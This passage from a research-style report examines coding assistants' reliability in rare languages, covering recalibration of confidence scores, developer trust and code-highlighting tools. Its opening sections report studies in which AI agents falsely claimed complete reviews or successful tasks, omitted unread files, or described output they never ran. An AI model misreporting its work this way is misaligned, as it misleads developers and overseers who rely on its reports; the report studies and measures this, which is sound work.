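Newer models have the same problem. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* gave twelve models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, sets of files to review. In 68% of runs, the agents left at least one file unopened. They claimed a complete review in 53% of those incomplete runs and didn't mention the gap in another 27%. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file. An agent might also falsely claim to have read a rare library's documentation,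 so it is worth checking in the log whether it opened the page.

Agents' admissions of failure seem more trustworthy than their claims of success. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build or improve other agents, then compared 61 final reports with the records of the work. The records contradicted 9 of the 40 reports that claimed completion and none of the 21 that admitted partial failure. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

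Some models report their failures more often than others. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), where agents write code to control robots, OpenAI's Astra reported failure in 70% of its failed attempts, compared with 37% and 29% for two systems using Anthropic's Opus models. Many of the other failed attempts ended without a claim of success or failure, partly because the agent ran out of budget. Astra claimed success in 15% of its failed attempts, and the Opus systems did so in 34% and 27% of theirs.

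In *RUIBench* (2026), another set of robot tasks, agents claimed success at the end of 87.5% of their failed attempts. Feedback on which actions had failed lowered this share only to 81.2%. Such feedback can't catch every failure, because a task can fail even when each action succeeds.

A second model can compare the agent's report with the log. When the researchers who examined the 435 reports simply asked GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims, it found 60% of them, and 79% of its flags were correct. With detailed instructions based on common types of false claim, it found 87%, and 91% of its flags were correct. In a rare language such as Gleam, comparing the report with the log may be easier than judging the code, because seeing that an agent never ran its tests takes little knowledge of the language.

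### Self-assessment by language

No study has measured how a language's rarity affects agents' self-assessment. Kaddour's group doesn't break its results down by language, and neither do the studies of false claims. *Confident and Wrong* (2026), which examines coding agents' undetected failures in Python, suggests that a compiler may catch some overconfident edits in other languages but leaves the question open. Other studies report results by language, but only for accuracy. In *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), for example, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 36% of 60 Python tasks and 15% of 60 Go tasks, but the tasks differed and Go isn't rare.

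*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) compares confidence scores on tasks in Bash, SQL and Python. Three small open models each ran up to ten commands per task and saw the results. The table shows the range of AUROCs across the models.

| Language | Tasks solved | Token probability | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bash | 23–34% | 0.48–0.63 | 0.65–0.81 |
| SQL | 50–71% | 0.45–0.70 | 0.79–0.84 |
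| Python | 36–51% | 0.51–0.56 | 0.71–0.78 |

The hidden-state score uses the model's internal state at the end of each action, and it ranked attempts much better than token probability did in every language. But the researchers adjusted all the scores separately for each language, using its results, which removes any difference in overconfidence between languages, and all three languages are common.

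Agents in Wu's study were told to submit a program once it passed all the visible tests. Gemma submitted 82 of 100 programs in Python but only 49 in OCaml, so a developer would have had some warning of its difficulties in OCaml. However, the other 51 OCaml runs ended because they reached the time or turn limit, so they don't show that Gemma doubted its own work.

A direct test would give an agent the same tasks in Python and Gleam, with a working compiler for each and hidden tests. The evaluator would record the agent's confidence before it starts and when it finishes, along with the claims in its final report. Repeated compiler errors might make the agent more cautious in Gleam than a model that writes a single draft. Or its confidence might recover as soon as the code compiles, as happened in the dark-mode task once there was a plausible patch.

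## Correcting confidence scores for each language

If an assistant is overconfident in a rare language such as Gleam, a team can recalibrate its confidence scores without changing the model. The team fits the correction by comparing past scores with how often the programs worked. But a correction fitted mostly on Python may be wrong for Gleam, and one fitted only on Gleam needs tested Gleam programs, which are scarce.

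### Recalibration step by step

1. Have the assistant write programs for tasks with tests, and record its confidence and the result for each program.
2. Divide the tasks into two parts, keeping all answers to a problem and all its translations together.
3. Use the first part to fit a rule that turns old scores into new ones.
4. Apply the rule to the second part and measure calibration there.

The second part is necessary because a flexible rule can fit chance results. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) adds that the data must be representative, and that a guarantee based on too little data may be too weak to be meaningful.

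The most common rule is Platt scaling, which fits a curve with two parameters, *a* and *b*. For an average token probability *p*, Campos and colleagues use the form

new confidence = σ(*a* × ln *p* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

With *a* = 20 and *b* = 1.5, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.62 and a score of 0.85 becomes 0.15. If the old scores are unrelated to correctness, the fitted *a* is near zero and every program gets a score of roughly the average pass rate.

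Histogram binning sorts the scores into bins and shifts the scores in each bin by their average error. If 40 programs have scores near 0.90 and 22 of them pass, their new score is 0.55. Binning can fit any pattern, even one where accuracy falls as confidence rises. But using 20 bins requires estimating 20 numbers instead of two. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* avoids binning because it tends to overfit on software benchmarks of the usual size.

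### Adding the language

Both rules convert a given original score to the same new score in every language. In the invented example below, the original scores are right in Python but much too high in a rare language.

| Language | Original confidence | Programs that pass | One Platt curve | Group regression | Grouped linear binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 90% | 45 of 50 | 75% | 90% | 90% |
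| Python | 70% | 35 of 50 | 45% | 70% | 70% |
| Rare | 90% | 30 of 50 | 75% | 50% | 60% |
| Rare | 70% | 10 of 50 | 45% | 30% | 20% |

The single Platt curve is calibrated over all 200 programs taken together, but it makes the Python scores 15 to 25 points too low and leaves the rare-language scores 15 to 25 points too high.

Group-conditional regression adds a fixed amount to every score in a language, chosen to minimise the Brier score. Here it adds nothing in Python and subtracts 40 points in the rare language. The average score is then right in both languages, but each of the two confidence levels in the rare language is still off by 10 points. Groups can also overlap, so the method has to fit all the adjustments together. For example, a long program in the rare language might get one adjustment for its language and another for its length.

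Multicalibration also requires the scores to be right at each level within each group. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced it as a protection against discrimination in predictions such as whether someone will repay a loan. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* adapted it to language models with a method called iterative grouped linear binning (IGLB):

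1. For each language and each of several thresholds, form one set of the answers with confidence at or below the threshold and another of those at or above it.
2. In each set, square the average gap between confidence and results, and multiply it by the set's share of all answers. Select the set with the largest value.
3. Fit a Platt-type curve to that set alone and replace its scores.
4. Repeat until the Brier score on separate validation problems stops improving, or until the selected set is too small.

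In the example, the method first selects all the rare-language answers, which are half of the total and have an average gap of 40 points (0.5 × 0.4² = 0.08). The low-confidence answers alone have a larger gap of 50 points but are only a quarter of the total (0.25 × 0.5² = 0.06). A single curve then brings the scores to 60% and 20%, which leaves no error.

Multiplying by the share of answers puts rare languages at a disadvantage. A 50-point gap in a language with 2% of the answers has a value of 0.005, while a 10-point gap in one with 90% has a value of 0.009. The method would correct the common language first, and could never correct the rare one if its value falls below the minimum size in step 4. A team can avoid this by using the same number of answers in every language.

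*MCGrad* (2025) searches for the kinds of input where the confidence scores are most wrong, without needing a list of groups. This helps if a team doesn't know which tasks have inaccurate scores, but finding a problem within Gleam still requires enough Gleam examples.

### Results in 40 languages

In December 2025, Campos's group published the first study of multicalibration for generated code. Three open models (Qwen3-Coder, GPT-OSS-20B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1) each wrote ten programs for each of 5,714 problems from MultiPL-E, McEval and LiveCodeBench, for a total of 171,420 programs. The confidence score before correction was the geometric mean of the probabilities of all output tokens, including the reasoning.

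The researchers grouped the programs by language, length and complexity. On McEval, which covers 40 languages, grouping by language alone improved the skill score more than grouping by length or complexity alone, and using all three worked best. Qwen3-Coder's skill score was −0.243 without correction, 0.160 with Platt scaling, 0.297 with group regression and 0.317 with IGLB.

The table shows the group calibration error (gASCE) of Qwen3-Coder in four of the languages.

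| Language | No correction | Platt scaling | Group regression | IGLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rust | 0.556 | 0.250 | 0.037 | 0.036 |
| C | 0.130 | 0.039 | 0.026 | 0.019 |
| Lua | 0.119 | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.033 |
| Python | 0.064 | 0.051 | 0.037 | 0.027 |

Square roots give a typical gap in Rust of 75 points before correction, 50 with Platt scaling and 19 with IGLB. Platt scaling left a large gap because it used one curve for all 40 languages.

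Rust's initial gap of 75 points means that most of the Rust programs failed, yet Rust isn't a rare language. Lua has much less public code than C, but the errors were about the same for both. McEval's tasks differ between languages, so the Rust tasks may have been harder. Rarity alone doesn't predict which language needs the largest correction, so a team has to test each one.

Group regression did about as well as IGLB in Rust, and on MultiPL-E it had a higher skill score than IGLB for all three models. It estimates only one number per language, which helps when there are few examples.

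The small differences in the table are probably noise. McEval has about 43 problems per language, which the researchers split into fitting, validation and test sets. If nine problems per language were left for testing, half of the programs passed, and the ten answers to each problem passed or failed together, even a perfectly calibrated score would have an average error of about 0.03. The difference between 0.031 and 0.033 in Lua is too small to be informative, but the drop from 0.250 to 0.036 in Rust is hard to explain by chance.

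An older method, iterative grouped histogram binning, did much worse, with a skill of −0.122 for Qwen3-Coder on McEval. It corrects one bin in one group at a time, which makes it prone to overfitting. Its stopping rule may also have contributed. The method stops once every group is within the multicalibration limit, and a language with one-fortieth of the answers is always within that limit, however large its error.

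The largest gains may have little to do with judging code. On LiveCodeBench, which contains only Python, GPT-OSS's skill was 0.187 with Platt scaling and 0.764 with IGLB. Most of its failures were answers without usable code, so the length groups may just have identified those answers. On McEval, part of the gain from language groups must come from identifying languages with low pass rates, and that doesn't help a developer rank Rust programs against each other.

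### Results from 24.8 million completions

Recalibration was much less useful in a study of everyday programming. *Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?* (Koohestani, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2025) analysed 24.8 million code completions that JetBrains editors showed to developers in the first half of 2025. The completions were in Java, Python and Kotlin and came from Mellum, a JetBrains model with 4 billion parameters.

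The researchers fitted Platt curves on about 20,000 other examples, in which the model had to fill in a deleted piece of code. The label measured how closely the model's code matched the original. They fitted one general curve and one for each language, then tested whether the new scores matched the rate at which developers accepted completions.

| Language | Acceptance rate | ECE, no correction | ECE, general curve | ECE, own curve | Skill, general curve | Skill, own curve |
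|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 28.1% | 0.300 | 0.082 | 0.100 | −0.006 | −0.022 |
| Python | 24.3% | 0.298 | 0.096 | 0.083 | −0.018 | −0.005 |
| Kotlin | 23.4% | 0.317 | 0.112 | 0.116 | −0.059 | −0.065 |

Across all three languages, the general curve cut the ECE from 0.301 to 0.092. But its skill was −0.015, so always giving the average acceptance rate of 26% as the confidence would have worked slightly better. Separate curves for each language helped a little in Python and made the scores slightly worse in Java and Kotlin.

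The two studies differ partly because they tested against different outcomes. Campos's group fitted and tested its corrections on whether programs passed their tests. Koohestani and colleagues point out that a developer may reject correct code because they prefer another solution, or accept wrong code and fix it later. Token probabilities may be poor predictors of such choices. The JetBrains curves were also fitted to similarity but tested on acceptance, which probably accounts for some of the remaining error.

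The other reason is that the three languages are all popular and have similar acceptance rates. Based on the published figures, using each language's acceptance rate as the confidence score for all its completions would produce a skill of only 0.002. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) proves that adding groups can reduce the Brier score only if they reveal errors that the existing groups don't. Grouping by language revealed large errors in McEval, but there was little for it to reveal in the JetBrains data. The JetBrains result is therefore weak evidence against a separate correction for Gleam, where pass rates can be 50 points or more below those in Python.

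Grouping by developer worked better than grouping by language. Continually updating a curve with each developer's decisions lowered the ECE to 0.066 and raised the skill to 0.020. A separate curve for each combination of developer and project did slightly worse on average, and its skill was −0.040 for the least active combinations. Such narrow groups had too little data, and a separate curve for a rare language could fail for the same reason.

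### When a language has few tested programs

A correction based on very few examples can make calibration worse. In *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024) tried temperature scaling, a one-parameter variant of Platt scaling, with 20 labelled examples from each mixture of subjects. On two sets of questions with fixed answer options, it raised the ECE of Google's PaLM 2 from 0.059 to 0.094 and from 0.063 to 0.079. They chose the temperature with the lowest ECE on those 20 examples, and an ECE from so few examples is mostly noise.

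With 20 or 30 tested programs, a team should therefore estimate as few quantities as possible, starting with the pass rate. It can keep a general curve and shift all scores in the language until their average equals that rate. If the general curve doesn't rank programs well in the language, the simplest fallback is to use the pass rate as every program's score. This score can't rank programs, but it gives users a useful warning when, for example, only 1% of programs work.

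The pass rate is itself uncertain, and there are two common ways to steady it. One is to pool the results with those of a related language. The other is shrinkage, which moves the measured rate towards a prediction:

estimate = *w* × measured rate + (1 − *w*) × prediction, with *w* = *A* / (*A* + *s*²).

Here *s* is the standard error of the measured rate, and *A* is the variance of true pass rates around their predictions. The prediction gets more weight when there are fewer tests or when predictions are more accurate.

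Suppose an assistant's true pass rate in a rare language is 30% and the team has 20 tasks, which makes *s* about 10 points. The table compares four estimates. The third uses the average of all languages, 70%, as its prediction, and languages typically differ from that average by 20 points. The fourth uses a better predictor, which gives 35% and is typically wrong by 10 points.

| Method | Average estimate | Typical error |
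|---|---|---|
| Measured pass rate | 30% | 10 points |
| Pooling with 20 tasks in a related language whose pass rate is 45% | 38% | 11 points |
| Shrinking towards the average of all languages | 38% | 12 points |
| Shrinking towards the better prediction | 33% | 6 points |

Shrinking each language's estimated pass rate towards the overall average reduces the total error across languages. But rare languages tend to have below-average pass rates, so shrinking usually raises their estimates and brings back some of the overconfidence that the correction was supposed to remove. Shrinking towards a prediction based on the language's repository count or the pass rates of earlier models could work better. Earlier models may be a poor guide, however, if the vendor has since trained the assistant specifically on that language.

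If no program passes, *s* is zero and the prediction gets no weight, so the team should calculate *s* from the predicted rate instead.

Tests on general questions support using a good predictor. In *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024) estimated the accuracy of four small models on many topics. Shrinking each topic's measured accuracy towards a regression prediction gave, on average, a squared error 30% lower than using the measured accuracy alone and 20% lower than using the prediction alone.

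Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-4 on 34 types of task with about 27 labelled answers each. Estimates based only on each type's own results had a typical error of 8.2 points, and shrinking them towards a common average hardly reduced it. The error fell to 5.9 points when the estimates also used the share of earlier models that had solved each question and information from related types of task.

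*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) notes that evaluators often merge small groups into mixed categories. A single category called "rare languages", for example, would hide the large gap between Racket and Gleam. The paper's method is safer than simply pooling related groups because it estimates from the data how similar they are.

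A program can also form the groups automatically. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* uses local Platt scaling, which sorts code changes into clusters by their text and confidence, then fits a curve for each cluster. A change that fits no cluster gets the general curve or keeps its original score. Local curves did better than a single curve, especially for changes requested in code reviews, but all the languages in the tests were common. A Gleam program might well fit no cluster, and either fallback could leave its score much too high, so it would be safer to use the pass rate for Gleam as the score.

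Another option is to learn the correction from other languages. Li and colleagues trained a second model on many mixtures of subjects, using questions with known answers. The model used 20 unlabelled questions from a new mixture to predict how to adjust the scores, which cut PaLM 2's ECE from 0.059 to 0.045 and from 0.063 to 0.053. Its confidence thresholds were also better than those chosen using 20 labelled examples, even for subjects it hadn't been trained on. Applying this method to code would require tested programs in many languages, but none in the new one.

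Fedorova and colleagues used features of the model's written reasoning to correct its confidence scores, such as whether the reasoning included several plausible answers. One set of answers in computer security looked well calibrated overall, with a mean confidence of 76% and an accuracy of 75%, but accuracy was only 50% where the reasoning included several plausible answers and 91% for the rest. Corrections based on such features alone improved calibration across topics, even though the method had no information about the topic.

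The study covered general questions, but code has comparable features, such as whether a program compiles and whether every function it calls exists in the installed library. These features mean much the same in Gleam as in Python. A team could use them to fit a confidence correction on languages with plenty of tests, then check whether it also works on its few Gleam tasks.

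## How far developers trust code they cannot easily judge

Most developers never see a confidence score. They decide whether to use an assistant's code by reading it, running it, or going by their general opinion of the tool. Reading helps least when they don't know the language.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating and Designing for Trust in AI-powered Code Generation Tools*, define it as the expectation that a system will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as putting a generated function into a project without checking it. The two can diverge. In Solidity's 2025 developer survey, 88% of respondents used AI tools at least monthly and 45% distrusted the output, so at least a third did both. (Solidity is a specialised language for programs that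 run on a blockchain.)

Developers' reliance on a coding assistant is appropriate when it matches the tool's accuracy, so that they use the code that works and reject or repair the rest. Overtrust means relying on code more than its reliability warrants, and undertrust means rejecting code that works.

An acceptance rate doesn't show whether developers accept the programs that work. Suppose an assistant writes 100 programs, 40 of which work, and two developers each accept 40. One chooses at random and will typically accept 16 working programs and 24 broken ones. The other accepts 36 working programs and 4 broken ones. Both acceptance rates match the assistant's accuracy, but only the second developer's reliance is close to appropriate.

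Acceptance also depends on things that have little to do with the code. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) analysed 66,329 interactions at a large technology company. Developers tended to accept suggestions more often when they or their projects had high past acceptance rates, and when they used older versions of their editor. A high past rate could mean that the developer is trusting, or that the assistant works well on that project.

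### Unfamiliar languages and rare languages

Assistants make more mistakes in a rare language, and the developer is likely to miss more of them because few people know the language well. The invented figures below show how the two problems multiply.

| Language | Programs that are broken | Broken programs the developer misses | Broken programs accepted, as a share of all programs |
|---|---|---|---|
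| Common, known to the developer | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Common, new to the developer | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| Rare, known to the developer | 60% | 20% | 12% |
| Rare, new to the developer | 60% | 60% | 36% |

Developers use assistants for unfamiliar work. Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, asked Microsoft developers what AI lets them do at work that they couldn't do before. Of 331 answers, 24.2% described work beyond the person's own skill, knowledge or capacity, including work in unfamiliar languages and frameworks, while 45% described familiar work done faster. One developer who had never had time to learn React now contributed to front-end code. But React is a very common JavaScript framework, so this developer belongs in the second row of the table, not the fourth. The question also invited examples of new work, so the answers don't show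 how much of it people do.

Developers' use of assistants may not rise steadily as their familiarity with a task falls. In *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow reports that developers mainly use AI to generate code in familiar areas (67%) and to debug (61%). *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) found that willingness to use an assistant depends on how familiar the task is, and singles out very familiar and very unfamiliar tasks.

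Still, developers may rely on the assistant more within each unfamiliar task. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) cites earlier work in which people relied on an AI more when checking its output took more effort. Checking a Gleam function takes a lot of effort for someone who first has to learn Gleam.

### Learning a new library with an assistant

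In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised experiment on developers using a library that was new to them. According to InfoQ (2026), the participants were 52 mostly junior engineers who had used Python at least weekly for a year or more. They learned Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several operations at once, by completing two coding tasks with or without an AI assistant, and then took a quiz on it.

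The group with the assistant scored 17% lower on the quiz than the group without it and wasn't significantly faster. Among developers with the assistant, those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, and those who had it write the code scored below 40%. The second comparison is weaker evidence because the developers chose how to use the assistant, and the more curious ones may have asked more questions.

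The result suggests that someone who delegates their first program in a new library will be poorly prepared to check the second. But the experiment measured understanding, not how often people accepted wrong code. All participants also used the same library, so the experiment can't show whether a library's rarity matters.

Students in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) described a similar loss of control. Several kept using output they couldn't fully follow, though they knew it might be wrong, and later needed AI to fix the resulting bugs. One student's database request kept failing because a time was in the wrong format. The first model explained the problem and applied several fixes, all wrong. A second model found the cause immediately. Switching models may help less in a rare language if both models have seen little of it.

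People who use AI to learn usually also consult other sources. In a survey by Stack Overflow (2026), only 1% used AI alone, and 58% combined it with technical documentation. But the documentation for a young language such as Cangjie may be unfinished.

### How scientists check generated code

Scientists often program in languages and libraries they know only partly, and few have a software team to review their work. In a study that appeared in September 2026, O'Brien and colleagues analysed 506 survey responses collected in July and August 2025, mostly from people at American universities. Each respondent described one recent task, how they used an AI tool for it, and how they decided whether the result was acceptable.

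| Check reported | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot | 16.2% |
| Used domain knowledge or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Compared the output with a known result | 7.5% |
| Used a test suite | 2.8% |
| Asked another person to review it | 2.0% |

Respondents may have done other checks that they didn't mention. The researchers counted "I tested it" as running the code unless the respondent clearly meant a test suite.

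Running the code catches most invented functions but not valid code that does the wrong thing, such as "x[-1]" carried over from Python to R. A developer who doesn't know R could catch that error by comparing the output with a known result. One respondent made two small data files with obvious right answers and ran the code on them.

Unfamiliar tools came up especially often in accounts of debugging. One respondent with a Python background used AI to narrow down the causes of C++ errors they didn't recognise. In 31 of the 88 debugging accounts, respondents said their only check was running the code, typically to see whether the error had gone. Respondents were slightly less confident in their evaluation when debugging (3.86 on a five-point scale) than in other tasks (4.19). Some checked more when they knew less, including one who compared the tool's suggestions with a specialist forum or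 Stack Overflow when an error was unfamiliar.

Respondents' confidence in their evaluation of the code was almost unrelated to the number of checks they reported (a correlation of 0.05). It was more closely related to their confidence in the tool (0.33) and in their own ability to do the task without AI (0.30). More experienced programmers didn't report more checks. A scientist's confidence that the code works may therefore reflect their opinion of the tool, which was mainly ChatGPT for 62% of the sample, rather than careful testing.

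The study didn't measure whether the code was right, so it can't show how much of this confidence was misplaced. It also didn't compare languages. Most respondents used Python or R, and only a few used rarer languages such as Julia or Fortran.

### Confidence in code that is wrong

The best-known evidence of misplaced confidence comes from a study in which Neil Perry and colleagues gave security-related programming tasks to 47 people, some of whom had an AI assistant. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), people with the assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure. That assistant is now several generations old, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current tools. The finding is still concerning because developers who are more confident in their code's security have less reason to check it.

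More recent observations suggest that developers still don't match their caution to the risk. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional engineers and watched them write security-relevant code with Gemini 2.5 Pro. None mentioned security requirements in their first prompt, even though some had just described the relevant dangers in the interview. They gave similar trust to routine code and to code that security depended on, and the tool didn't distinguish between the two. The share of their career spent using AI tools didn't reliably predict their performance. With 15 people and no control group, the study can't show that the assistant caused this behaviour.

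An experiment by Singh and colleagues, also summarised by Rahman's group, comes closer to measuring overtrust. The researchers asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed code revision, and varied the complexity of the code and whether a label attributed it to a human or an AI. The label had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. If they did so because complex code is harder to judge, they could also accept more incorrect revisions in an unfamiliar language, though the experiment didn't vary the language.

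Features that make code easier to read can affect how much of it people use. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, Li, Treude and Turel (2025) gave 173 programmers AI-generated JavaScript solutions with or without AI-written comments. They measured adoption by comparing the solutions with the code participants submitted, which is more objective than asking people what they did. Comments affected adoption regardless of the programmer's expertise. This could matter in a rare language, because a model can write a clear English comment above a call to a Gleam function that doesn't exist.

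*From Prompting to Verification* (2026) cites research in which reviewers of AI-generated code tended to scan its structure instead of examining the details. Scanning the structure would be a poor way to find errors in a rare language if, as in PyLang, the program's plan is usually sound and only the details are wrong.

### Distrust of code that may be right

Code reviewers often start out sceptical of AI. In October 2026, Rahman and colleagues published a survey of 239 practitioners in 31 countries about pull requests, which are proposed changes that someone reviews before they enter a project. Each respondent answered the same questions about changes written by people and changes written mainly by AI.

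| | Written by people | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Low or very low initial trust | 6.7% | 40.2% |
| Would block approval if part of the change remained uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Would approve after reasoning through the critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |

The last row describes what most often convinced reviewers that they had checked enough. A reviewer who doesn't know Gleam can't easily reason through critical cases in it, so a strict one would probably block even a correct change.

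Developers can still doubt AI-written code after it passes automated checks. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how willing they were to accept, without asking for more explanation, a revision that had passed such checks. For refactors, which reorganise code without changing what it does, 146 respondents were less willing to accept the AI-written revision than the human-written one, and 21 were more willing. For added tests, 81 were less willing and 39 were more willing. The question about AI always came second and specifically mentioned explanation from a human, so the real effect of AI authorship is probably smaller.

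Both surveys measured attitudes and intentions, and neither included code known to be right or wrong. Lower trust in AI-written changes is appropriate if they fail more often. Rahman's group also describes an experiment in which 37 students accepted changes labelled as machine-written slightly less often, but that study concerned a repair tool that predated large language models.

Sergeyuk, Zakharov and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Experience in Integrated Development Environments*, reviewed 89 studies and listed over-reliance, particularly by novices, as one of the main challenges. But trusting assistants too little could also be harmful in rare languages. With a syntax summary in the prompt, GPT-5 solved about half of the Cangjie tasks, so a developer who rejected everything because of its earlier failures would throw away many working programs.

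The largest recent survey suggests that most developers see their trust as conditional. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026*, 14,304 people answered a question about trust in AI output:

- 48.0% trust it when they can easily verify it.
- 16.3% trust it for many tasks, but not for important work decisions.
- 16.3% trust it only for low-risk tasks.
- 12.3% don't trust it for most tasks.
- 6.6% trust it for many tasks, including important decisions.

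Stack Overflow reports that trust rose from 31% in 2025 to 87% in 2026, but the two surveys asked different questions. The 2025 survey asked about trust in the accuracy of AI tools, and ADTmag (2026) reports that 46% distrusted it and 33% trusted it. The 87% is the total for the four 2026 answers that express some trust. It includes people who trust output only after verifying it, who could have chosen "distrust" in 2025.

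Going by their own answers, nearly half of these developers should be cautious in a language where they can't easily verify the output, but the survey doesn't show whether they are.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies both varies how rare a language is and measures how much developers rely on the code. Shen and Tamkin used an unfamiliar library but measured understanding rather than reliance. Singh's group measured acceptance of wrong code, but varied complexity rather than rarity. The JetBrains logs cover only three common languages and record which completions developers accepted, but not which were correct. The claim that developers overtrust assistants most in rare languages is therefore plausible but untested.

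Researchers could give developers the same functions in Python and Gleam, half of them correct and half with planted errors, and record which ones they accept. Keeping the error rate the same in both languages would separate the developers' ability to judge code from the assistant's accuracy. Including both developers who know Gleam and developers who don't would show whether familiarity explains any difference between the languages.

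If developers accepted 30% of the faulty functions in Python and 50% in Gleam, the experiment would need about 90 independent decisions on faulty functions in each language to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Decisions on the correct functions would show whether the same developers also reject more working code in Gleam. Finding 90 people who know Gleam well could be the hardest part of the study, though people who don't know it would be easy to find.

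## Showing developers where code may be wrong

Someone who can't judge Gleam code by reading it could still check it efficiently if the editor showed where to look. A warning can cover a token, a line, a function or the whole answer. It can be a colour, a number, a sentence, a list of alternatives or a link to the documentation. The assistant can also leave the doubtful part blank or give no answer.

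Longer programs make these choices harder. Suppose 20 of 1,000 lines are wrong, and a warning system flags 80% of the wrong lines and 10% of the right ones. The developer gets 114 flags, but only 16 mark wrong lines. If 200 lines are wrong, as could happen in a rare language, the same system produces 240 flags, and 160 mark wrong lines. Each flag is then more likely to mark a real error, but the developer has more than twice as many to check.

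### Highlighting unlikely tokens or likely edits

In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023; final version in *ACM Transactions on Computer-Human Interaction*, 2025), Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues tested two ways of choosing which tokens to highlight. The participants were 30 employees of a large American technology company, all with some Python experience.

Each participant did three short exercises, with up to ten minutes for each, and started each one from a faulty program written by Codex. In one exercise, the program had no highlights. In another, the editor highlighted tokens with a probability below about 0.69. In the third, it highlighted tokens that programmers were likely to change. The researchers randomised the order of the exercises and the type of highlighting used in each.

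To find the likely edits, the researchers had earlier asked nine other programmers to repair the same three programs, with six working on each. The researchers then highlighted the tokens that at least four of the six had changed. The two methods marked about the same amount of text across the three programs, 205 and 203 characters.

| | No highlights | Unlikely tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
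| Minutes per exercise | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 74% | 35% |
| Usefulness of highlights (1–7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Participants who ranked it first | 9 | 8 | 13 |

With likely edits highlighted, participants were significantly faster than with unlikely tokens highlighted, and they added significantly less code than with no highlights. The difference in tests passed could be due to chance. The time limit may have hidden a larger difference in speed, because 70% of participants ran out of time with no highlights or with unlikely tokens highlighted, compared with 44% with likely edits highlighted.

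Highlighting unlikely tokens had no measurable benefit. Participants left 74% of these tokens unchanged when the editor highlighted them and 77% when it didn't. Highlighting tokens that were likely to be edited did lead participants to change more of them. They left 35% of those tokens unchanged with highlights and 54% without.

The likely-edit highlights were a best case, since they came from people who had already repaired the same programs with tests to guide them. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that companies could train a general model on logs of how developers edit suggestions. This would be harder in a rare language, where there are fewer edits to learn from and developers overlook more errors, which then never appear in the logs as edits.

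Highlights also can't mark missing code. In an exercise on converting a number to base 7, deleting a highlighted "0" was enough to pass all the tests but left a special case unhandled. Three of the nine people who had the likely-edit highlights submitted that version. People without those highlights made the same mistake about as often, but several participants said they assumed unhighlighted code was correct.

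### Why a correct token can be improbable

A model naming a variable might give "total" a probability of 0.4 and "result" and "amount" 0.3 each. All three names work, but an editor that highlights low-probability tokens would highlight whichever one the model wrote. It wouldn't highlight a parameter's outdated name if the model still gave that name a high probability.

In the experiment, the unlikely tokens were often at the start of a loop or a return statement, where a programmer has several options. They also included comparison operators and new variable names. One of the Codex programs was mostly Ruby, although the exercise required Python. It closed blocks with "end" and wrote "false" without a capital letter. The editor highlighted neither error, but it highlighted "def", which is correct in both languages. Once the program had started in Ruby, "end" was probably easy to predict. Errors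 could go unhighlighted in the same way when a model writes Python-style code in a Gleam file.

Scoring only function names, as Jain's group did for cloud libraries, avoids much of this problem. *HiLDe* (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a second model to classify the alternatives at each token by whether they would change what the program does, change only its style, or make it invalid. The editor then highlights only the few places where the choice matters, and the developer can open a list of alternatives with short explanations.

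In a test with 18 people, mostly students, participants wrote significantly fewer security vulnerabilities with HiLDe than with an ordinary assistant. In one example, the list offers several ways of hashing a stored password, some more secure than others. It also includes "hashlib.hash", which doesn't exist, and the second model correctly labels it as invalid. But hashlib is well known and comes with Python. With a rare library, all the alternatives could be invented, and the second model might not label them correctly.

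### Calibrated scores for each line

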